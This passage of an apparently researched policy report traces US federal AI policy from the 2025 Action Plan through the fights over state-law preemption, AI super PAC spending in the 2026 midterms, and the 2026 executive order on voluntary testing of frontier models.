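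The researchers also disagreed about how many of the letters from individuals had substance. IFP described over 90 percent of them, or more than 8,300, as extremely short and non-substantive. Carvão and colleagues asked their model to discard any comment without a substantive opinion on AI policy, and it discarded only 485 in total. The two teams were looking for different things. A letter saying that AI companies had stolen the writer's drawings contains an opinion about policy, but perhaps no recommendation to list in a database. A government that uses AI to read public comments will also have to choose what to treat as substantive, and here that choice could decide whether thousands of people's letters counted.

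Individual letters are most useful when they contain facts officials don't have. An illustrator can describe which clients stopped hiring them and what those clients used instead, and a few hundred such accounts might show how a market is changing. A form letter omits those details. A large campaign can still warn an agency that a decision will meet angry and persistent opposition, which matters to elected officials even if it adds nothing to the argument.

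An organisation can combine many people's knowledge in one comment. The Federation of American Scientists, for instance, drew on its own staff and on ideas from the wider science community, as Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues (2025) explained after the plan came out. Counting comments undervalues such a response because it is only one entry in the docket.

The administration had not simply overlooked the copyright letters, since Trump argued in his speech announcing the plan that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it held back innovation. Officials could leave the letters' main objection out of the plan, whereas in a binding rulemaking they would have had to answer it once, however many people had raised it.

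### Testing for national-security risks

One safety recommendation did reach the plan. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and have NIST, the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department work with companies to test powerful models for national-security risks. The company wrote that developers like itself "should be required to test" for critical risks of this kind if there was evidence that AI systems posed them.

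Other organisations wanted some of the same things. Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, compared a selection of the submissions. Google and two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted the government to work with AI companies and intelligence agencies to evaluate threats such as espionage and biological weapons. The Center for Data Innovation, which had opposed Biden's compute thresholds, wanted to "preserve but refocus" the institute.

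The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has a section on keeping the government "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models". It warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Bullock (2025) singled out this passage for praise in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. Other sections cover biosecurity, responding to AI incidents, and research on interpretability (how models work inside) and control.

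The law firm Steptoe explained that the White House assigned evaluation to the testing centre, by then called CAISI. The White House did not adopt Anthropic's proposal to make testing compulsory.

So Anthropic got the tests it asked for, but not the requirement. This is weak evidence that its comment changed the plan, because the government had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024 and Commerce had confirmed in June 2025 that the work would go on. The comments may have mattered more before June, when the institute's future was in doubt. Officials deciding whether to close it could see that leading AI companies and a think tank that usually opposes new regulation wanted it to survive.

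OpenAI's submission matches the outcome more closely than Anthropic's does. It proposed a voluntary partnership under the Commerce Department, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute", that would give companies a single "front door" to the federal government. Less than three months later, Commerce renamed the institute and made it industry's main contact in government for testing. The idea of remaking the institute as a single point of contact is fairly distinctive, and OpenAI proposed it before Commerce acted, so the submission may have influenced the decision. However, the institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so Commerce could have got the same idea from the institute's existing work.

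### A ban on superintelligence

ControlAI asked for something much more drastic in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025). It wanted Congress to turn the AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator, with commissioners from both parties and the power to order a dangerous model shut down. It argued that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can might be only two to four years away, that companies planned to hand much of their research over to such systems, and that after that no company or country would be in control.

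The regulator would issue three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who would need it |
|---|---|
| Training | Developers training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Compute | Data centres and cloud companies with more than 10¹⁷ operations a second |
| Application | Developers building products on a licensed model |

It would also ban developers from building AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, improve other AI systems, or break out of their assigned environment.

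These thresholds were far lower than Biden's. His order required reports, not licences, for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and covered only computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. ControlAI's compute licence would have begun at a thousandth of that speed, or about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at full capacity, such a cluster would need more than three years to reach ControlAI's training threshold. The low limit would make it harder to hide a large training run by splitting it among many small sites, but it would also cover many data centres that could never train a frontier model alone.

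ControlAI tried to fit its case to the administration's aims. It said narrower AI, for uses such as cancer research and defence, was compatible with American dominance. It also suggested that Trump's dealmakers could negotiate an international agreement on AI, which it said could be "the biggest deal in human history".

None of the licences or prohibitions appears in the plan. Trump had revoked a much milder reporting duty on his first day in office, and his officials had described it in the notice as a burden. ControlAI's argument also contradicted the premise of the request, because ControlAI believed that superintelligence threatens the country that builds it and that winning the race would therefore not benefit the winner. The White House was unlikely to abandon the plan's goal because of a six-page comment, and only Congress could have created the regulator.

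ControlAI complained that nobody knew how to understand advanced AI or make it loyal, and the plan addresses that part of its worry by proposing investment in research on interpretability and control. But the White House treated this research as a way to build better AI, while ControlAI thought companies should not build superintelligence at all.

### The person who held the pen

Dean Ball drafted most of the plan. He had been a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University (National Cryptologic Foundation, *Dean Woodley Ball*), and also wrote a newsletter on AI policy. Ball recalled in Hyperdimensional's *Know Thyself* that Kratsios, the head of OSTP, had asked him to join the administration and lead the drafting. He started in mid-April, a month after the comment period closed, and left on 11 August for the Foundation for American Innovation,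 MeriTalk reported. The think tank announced his return in *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025).

Unlike most fellows, Ball has talked publicly about how he used his position. He said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that agencies sent conflicting changes to the draft, and that the person who "holds the pen" decides between them. If, for example, one department wanted firmer wording on testing and another wanted the passage removed, Ball could choose one or write a compromise. His office had only 25 or 30 staff, so there were few other specialists to overrule him.

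He also described strict limits on this power. On his last day in the job, he told the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025) that a White House adviser represents the president and must not quietly depart from the president's wishes. The personnel office had tested candidates for this by making them predict Trump's position on matters he had probably never discussed, such as how courts should treat liability for AI.

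Ball advised anyone considering a White House job to arrive with well-developed ideas, because they might have 20 minutes or an hour to settle a complicated question. People with so little time will mostly rely on what they already believe. A good argument deep in a public comment is unlikely to influence them unless someone has already shown it to them. Ball also got ideas directly from everyone he knew, including old high school classmates.

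Ball's views fit the plan well. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" who still has concerns about the future. The plan put no new safety duties on developers but supported testing and research on control. Ball had also co-written an April 2025 article, cited by Carvão and colleagues, arguing that state AI laws threaten innovation. The plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. But the White House was also backing a moratorium on state AI laws in Congress, so it probably did not need Ball to suggest the idea.

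The comments, the president's aims and Ball's views often agreed, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. The president's aims prevailed on copyright, where they conflicted with the comments, and on "woke AI", which few organisations had treated as a priority.

The safety measures are harder to explain by the president's aims alone. Trump's January order didn't mention testing or research on control, and Vance had said publicly that he wasn't there to discuss safety. Organisations had asked for both measures, and Ball was sympathetic. He is the likelier influence, because he could put them in the draft and defend them against objections, while a commenter could only suggest them. The plan might well have included the testing section without him, since Commerce was already doing that work. The inclusion of research on interpretability and control seems more likely to have depended on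 who was drafting the plan.

Even then, Kratsios deserves part of the credit for Ball's influence. Ball had been publishing his views for more than a year when Kratsios hired him, so Kratsios could tell roughly what kind of plan Ball would write. A think tank can train someone like Ball, but it has to wait for an official who wants to hire them.

In June 2026, Ball announced that he would join OpenAI on 6 July to lead a team that helps its leadership "shape frontier AI policy", according to Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* OpenAI has a large stake in the policy, and it now employs someone who knows how the White House weighs a request like the one it sent in March 2025. The job came almost a year after Ball left government and doesn't show that he favoured OpenAI while he was there.

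### Asking only about barriers

In the Action Plan, the White House told OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. OSTP published the request in the Federal Register in late September 2025 and took comments until 27 October. It acknowledged in the notice that the country can't get the benefits of AI through "complete de-regulation" and that good rules help people trust the technology, but all six of its questions were about obstacles to AI.

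OSTP asked which AI activities federal rules were holding back and which rules were responsible. It also asked whether agencies could use waivers or exemptions, how to change laws that don't fit AI, where existing rules were unclear, and whether problems within organisations were also obstacles. Its main concern was older rules that assume a person is in charge. A medical device rule, for example, may assume that a product stays the same after approval, but the developer of a diagnostic AI keeps updating it.

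In this request, OSTP didn't ask about rules that were missing or too weak. ControlAI's proposal for licences would have been out of place, although the February request had explicitly invited comments on risks and regulation. OSTP also wanted respondents to cite the section of the law that caused each problem, which a company's lawyers can do easily but an individual illustrator probably can't.

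The September request drew 793 comments, fewer than a tenth as many as the first. Its narrower questions may explain much of the difference, though the subject was also drier and the first request had attracted many letters about copyright. The September request asked for examples of burdensome rules, so the comments can show that a particular rule causes trouble, but not whether the country has too much regulation or too little. They are therefore weak evidence for any later claim by officials that AI companies face too many rules.

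In response to OSTP's question about barriers, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent an 11-page reply that was mostly about electricity, factories and training workers. In the last part, he argued that some federal rules make safety testing harder. Under export control law, showing certain technical information to a foreign citizen counts as an export, even inside the United States. A company that wants a foreign biologist to check whether its model could help make a weapon may therefore need a licence first. Lehane asked for general permission to do such work with vetted staff.

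He also asked the Justice Department to give companies immunity when they test, under strict controls, whether their models will produce sexual images of children. Without immunity, a tester who gets such an image might break the law by creating it. Both proposals would remove a legal obstacle and could make models safer, so they fit OSTP's questions well.

Lehane again raised the "front door" that OpenAI had proposed in March, and asked that CAISI get enough staff and technical resources to do the job. He also wanted Congress to reward companies that worked with the centre by shielding them from state laws on the safety and security of frontier models.

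## The fight over blocking state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In October, OpenAI asked for much narrower protection, from state laws on frontier AI. Supporters of a ban also tried to put one in the annual defence bill. When that failed, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Both sides then spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections.

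### Why state laws became a safety question

Preemption means that a federal measure overrides state laws on the same subject. It is common in American law and usually comes with a national standard, as with the federal rules for aircraft safety. But Congress had set no standard for frontier AI. Biden's reporting requirement ended in January 2025, and the government's testing centre relied on companies to volunteer their models. That left the states as the only US governments likely to impose binding safety rules on frontier developers.

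In September 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, written by state senator Scott Wiener. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident.

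Neither state had enacted its law when the House voted in May, so the ban would have stopped both before they took effect. It would also have mattered well beyond the two states, because a company that writes a safety plan to satisfy California will probably follow it for the same model everywhere.

### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed the ban on 22 May 2025 as section 43201 of Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The legal summary *Senate Passes OBBBA Without AI Moratorium, Preserving State Authority* describes a ban on both passing new AI laws and enforcing old ones. The ban covered far more than frontier models, and states would have lost most of their power over deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots for children. The bill passed by a single vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, later said she hadn't known the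 ban was in it.

Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to end debate. But senators can strike any part of a budget bill that has little to do with the budget, which would include a plain ban on state laws. Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. The text it released on 5 June linked the ten-year pause to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. A state could in theory turn down the money and keep its AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also put at risk a state's share of the $42 billion Congress had already provided for broadband.

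Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the most important holdout. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to stop people from using AI to imitate musicians' voices, and she also worried about how the pause would affect laws that protect children online. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt certain state laws, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so a company could still have argued in court that Tennessee's law was too burdensome.

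The deal lasted about a day. Late on Monday, 30 June, Blackburn withdrew, saying the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted from the New York Times in the R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ in 99-1 Senate vote*). She joined Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate approved the amendment at around 4:30 the next morning, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) by EPIC, a privacy group that had opposed the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no.

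Far fewer senators wanted states to regulate AI than the margin suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so four Republican votes were enough to remove the ban if every Democrat and independent also voted against it. Blackburn and Collins had sponsored the amendment, and Josh Hawley had been attacking the ban for weeks. Once the compromise collapsed, the remaining supporters had little reason to go on record for an unpopular provision that was about to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

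### The case for each side

According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, Trump's advisers on science and AI, also supported it. Sam Altman told Cruz in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of rules, PBS reported.

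Supporters of blocking state laws argued that complying with many different ones would be expensive. If one state requires a report on a safety incident within 72 hours, another allows 15 days, and a third defines an incident differently, a developer has to track all three rules for the same event. A large company can pay lawyers to do this, but a start-up with ten employees may struggle. Supporters also argued that a big state can end up setting policy for people in the other 49, who can't vote its legislators out.

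Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warned of a patchwork of more than 1,000 AI laws, but most of these were bills, many of which would never pass. Reason magazine counted nearly 100 state laws in force and nearly 1,000 bills pending. The argument about start-ups is much weaker for frontier safety laws than for state laws on hiring or lending. Hardly any start-up trains a model above 10²⁶ operations, while hiring and lending laws can reach any business that uses AI to choose applicants.

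Opponents could accept all of this and still reject the moratorium, because a patchwork of state laws is a reason to adopt one national standard, and the bill didn't contain one. Dario Amodei made this case in the New York Times in June 2025. He called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might change the world within two years, and asked for a federal law requiring companies to disclose how they test their models. Supporters could reply that Congress would remain free to pass such a law, but companies would have had much less reason to help it pass once they no longer faced state rules, since the threat of more state laws is a large part of why a federal standard appeals to them.

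### Who defeated it

The opposition was unusually broad. NBC News' *'Big, beautiful bill' passes Senate without AI-law moratorium* describes critics ranging from Greene to the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led a letter from a majority of Republican governors, and attorneys general from both parties also objected. Child-safety groups opposed the ban, as did AI safety organisations such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Anthropic was the main frontier developer to oppose it publicly.

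Cruz blamed others for the moratorium's defeat. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* lists China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups" among those he said had hated it. He didn't mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who also opposed it, and whose opposition was much harder for Republican senators to ignore.

The safety groups probably made a modest contribution. They campaigned against the ban, had allies in both parties, and may have helped its opponents find each other. But Blackburn explained her decision by pointing to children, artists and conservatives, while Sanders praised her for defending states' rights. Neither mentioned weapons or loss of control. Blackburn had also spent years on children's online safety and represented a state with a large music industry, so she had her own reasons to oppose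 the ban.

The ban's breadth also helped the safety groups. It threatened so many kinds of law that musicians, parents' groups and state officials had a reason to fight it. If Cruz had proposed to block only state laws on frontier models, most of these opponents would have lost little, and the safety groups might have been nearly alone in fighting it.

### The defence bill and the December order

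Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025. House Republican leaders, including Steve Scalise, considered adding it to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and members are reluctant to vote against. Trump publicly urged them to do that or pass a separate bill.

The new route was harder in one respect, because a defence bill needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate. Supporters would have needed at least seven senators from outside the Republican party. The state officials objected again, and many Republicans still disliked the idea. In early December the leaders left preemption out of the bill.

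On 11 December Trump signed an order that aimed for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order* (2025). An order can't cancel a state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most harmful. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* notes that he also threatened to withhold some federal funding, including broadband money, from states that did not comply. Cruz had tried to impose a similar condition by statute in June.

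Trump also told his advisers to work with Congress on a single national standard. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework* lists what the standard should include: protections for children, respect for copyright, prevention of censorship and measures to keep communities safe. The first three closely match Blackburn's "kids, creators, and conservatives". This is fairly good evidence that the White House had learned which objections sank the moratorium and was trying to answer them. Catastrophic risk is not on the list, which suggests that officials didn't think they had to win over the safety groups.

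The order didn't stop states from regulating AI. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month. Early in 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia publicly resisted and won his race for the state Senate in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). By July several more states had passed transparency laws. It is harder to know how many legislators quietly dropped a bill to avoid a lawsuit or federal pressure.

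### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to write rules that serve its own interests. People had suspected Altman of the same thing when he proposed AI licensing to the Senate in 2023.

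Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that California's law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. He also said Anthropic would prefer a uniform federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. The following February, when it announced a political donation, Anthropic (2026) argued more broadly that effective rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

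Amodei had a good answer on start-ups. Sacks was also wrong to hold one company mainly responsible for about 1,000 state bills, most of which had nothing to do with frontier models. Anthropic did not endorse SB 53 until September 2025, after the Senate vote.

The reply is less complete on competition between large companies. Anthropic already published safety plans and marketed itself to business customers as a careful developer, so a law requiring such plans would burden it less than a rival that had none. A company can sincerely believe in a rule that also gives it an advantage. It is more useful for a legislator to ask whether the rule would still be worth having if Anthropic had never supported it. Disclosure rules do fairly well on that test, since academics and state officials with nothing to sell had also argued for them.

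### The money

Both sides then turned to elections, mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on a race as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and a few executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the midterms.

In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) sorted the groups by their donors and aims. Gage runs the Higher Ground Institute, which studies the politics of AI.

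| Network | Main donors | What it wanted | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation and one national law that overrides the states | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
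| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make AI companies' money a liability for candidates | All 11 candidates they targeted lost |

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. By April 2026, it and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The group's founders copied the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily in 2024 against candidates who wanted to regulate it. Public First began a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the nonprofit arm's own total of $80 million at the end of June.

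Anthropic had given $20 million of that total in February, and it gave another $20 million in July. The February gift came with the position that Public First would oppose preempting state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. So the two networks disagreed more about what companies should have to accept in return for a national law than about whether to have one.

Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first gift as money to back candidates, and noted that the group was supporting Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. In July, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election. This restriction has less effect than it may seem to, because an organisation that pays for its staff and AI policy advertising with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors'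 money on candidates.

By Gage's count of federal filings, groups that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million for or against candidates for Congress. Leading the Future and its allies on the industry side spent $27.9 million, although they had promised to overwhelm their opponents. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future had received no new donations between July and September, which may mean that donors had lost confidence.

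### The New York primary

The most expensive contest was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this race. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him. Three other AI groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

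Bores, who wrote a frontier safety law, finished a close second in June. The industry network had kept him out of Congress, although he had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry may not have gained a vote in Congress. The campaign made Bores much better known. Fortune (2026) judged after 35 contests that AI companies were getting very little for their money.

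A super PAC can also hope that defeating one sponsor of a safety bill will discourage other legislators from writing one. That effect is hard to measure because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to introduce, but Fiefia's win on the same day gave legislators a reason to be less afraid.

### The November results

In the general election, Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other competitive race, backing the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Estimates of its spending there range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

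The network won mostly in safe seats, so its wins are weak evidence of its influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how backing likely winners inflates a group's record. The main cryptocurrency network advertised a success rate of about 92 percent, but most of its wins came from the 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, all of which it won. It won only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

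Public First backed candidates from both parties, so its results are a useful test of whether AI money decided races. Its Democrats, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado, won, but most of its Republicans lost. The Republicans should have done better if the group's money or message had been decisive. Party explains the pattern well, since Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and took control of both chambers. That wave also makes it hard to credit Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together for their perfect record, because almost all the candidates they opposed were Republicans. Gage gives the same warning.

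In an exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that anger over data centres helped Democrats in important races. But voters angry about electricity bills don't necessarily have a view on preemption or testing for biological weapons. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that AI had not decided most people's votes outside some local contests.

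### Winning races and changing votes

Helping to elect a candidate doesn't guarantee their support in Congress, and the AI super PACs' advertising gave winners little guidance on how to vote. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online campaigns and found opposite messages for different voters. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, its Republican arm called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that an advert for Gober didn't explicitly mention AI. A member who wins on such a campaign may feel grateful to the donors, but can't say that voters chose a position on state AI laws.

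The money may affect Congress mainly by changing what members expect in the next election. Hashim argues that members will fear the industry less after November, and that a strong federal safety law with narrower preemption is now much more likely. This is plausible, though the fear could return if the donors do better in 2028. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million at the end of the campaign and says it will continue.

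Democrats also disagree among themselves. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the large and varied new majority to split over what to do. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, reads the result as support for AI safeguards, but she had co-sponsored a bill that would block some state laws for three years. Any new law will also need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

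Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco in the election with Public First's support. From January 2027, he can vote on whether federal law should override SB 53.

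## The 2026 order on testing frontier models, and the models withheld from release

The Trump administration, which had tried to stop states from regulating AI, began restricting frontier models itself in 2026, while rival AI networks were spending millions on that year's primaries. In April, Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous to release. In May, Trump called off an order on testing such models after David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied him. He signed a milder version on 2 June. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced two newer Anthropic models off the market. The White House finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it.

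### A model that Anthropic held back

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Mythos also found several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and combined them to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

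Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in their own software before criminals got a similar model. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, expected other companies to have similar models within months and Chinese developers to publish open-weight versions in 12 to 18 months.

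Outside tests of Mythos matter more than Anthropic's own account, because an AI company can gain customers by describing its product as frighteningly powerful. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. By early May OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable.

### How the warning reached the White House

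Anthropic said it had briefed senior officials before the announcement, along with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, cites only the company for this. But the Treasury was clearly not surprised. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met bank chiefs to make sure they were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

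Anthropic was an unlikely adviser to the Trump administration. It had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. In February Trump wrote that the government would not do business with the company again, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. A federal judge blocked Trump's wider ban in March (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

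Even so, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Dario Amodei on 17 April. Bessent believed there was "a role for government to play here", a person familiar with his thinking said in Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). Civilian agencies also wanted to use Mythos, which could, for example, help the Energy Department look for weaknesses in the electricity grid.

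People who disliked Anthropic provided the best evidence that its warning worked. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), an official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos to find "friendly ears in the government", then admitted, "They're succeeding." Sacks, who had accused the company of fear-mongering the previous October, said on his podcast that this time the danger was "more on the real side".

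It's harder to say how much credit Anthropic deserves. OpenAI had a comparable model within about a month, so officials would have faced the same problem by early summer. By holding its model back and briefing officials first, Anthropic probably affected when the government reacted and whom it listened to. The administration had heard general arguments about dangerous models for more than a year without doing much about them, but a list of flaws in software that the Treasury and the banks were running was much harder to dismiss.

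### The rival camps

By early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not be able to block them. People at the leading companies told Axios they were cooperating, partly because it might help them avoid something stricter.

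Trump's advisers disagreed about how far to go. Bessent took the danger seriously and led much of the response. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, an idea Gary Marcus had recommended to the Senate three years earlier. Wiles rebuked Hassett on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were competing to run the tests.

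Officials disagreed even within the same office. Semafor reported that some of those most receptive to the technology industry's objections worked at Hassett's own council, and others in Vice President Vance's office. A lobbyist who failed to persuade one adviser could therefore try a colleague.

### The cancelled signing

The White House settled on a voluntary system. Under the draft order, a developer could give security agencies access to a model up to 90 days before release. On 20 May, officials invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington.

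Sacks had phoned Trump that morning and told him that the voluntary review would work like a licence and slow companies down, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Sacks had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in late March, but he still attended briefings on the order that week, where he reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it. A few weeks earlier, he had seemed to accept that companies should release models like Mythos in stages, as Dean Ball, who had drafted the AI Action Plan, noted in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

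Musk and Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced models, made similar calls, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the order, so not all of the industry resisted regulation.

The evidence that the calls stopped the signing is unusually good. The decision came within hours of Sacks's call. Trump told reporters he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China, one of Sacks's main arguments, and an official complained that Sacks had "derailed" the order. Trump may not have needed much persuading, since another source said he "just hates regulation". But the White House had invited the guests only the day before, so something changed overnight.

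The callers won less than it first appeared, because the order Trump signed twelve days later was largely the same as the leaked draft. The notable difference was that the period for government access had fallen from 90 days to 30, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The analysis describes the change as a probable compromise between officials worried about security and those closer to the industry.

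Officials also had a practical reason to shorten the review period, though they did so only after the calls: it would make the testers' job easier. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out that companies recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models under review at any time with a 90-day period, but only two with a 30-day one.

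### What Trump signed

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the government's own defences. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal computer systems. He also told CISA, which had lost about a third of its staff since 2025, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

Section 3 of the order, as the White House issued it, covers testing. A company finishing a model that is very good at hacking, for example, can ask the government whether it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified set of cyber tests and a threshold set by officials. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days. The company then releases the model to "trusted partners" chosen with the government, such as power companies,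 so that they can repair their systems before everyone else gets it.

The 30 days end when those partners get the model, and the order sets no date for public release. Every step is voluntary, and Trump specified that the section does not authorise a compulsory licence, "preclearance" or permit for new models.

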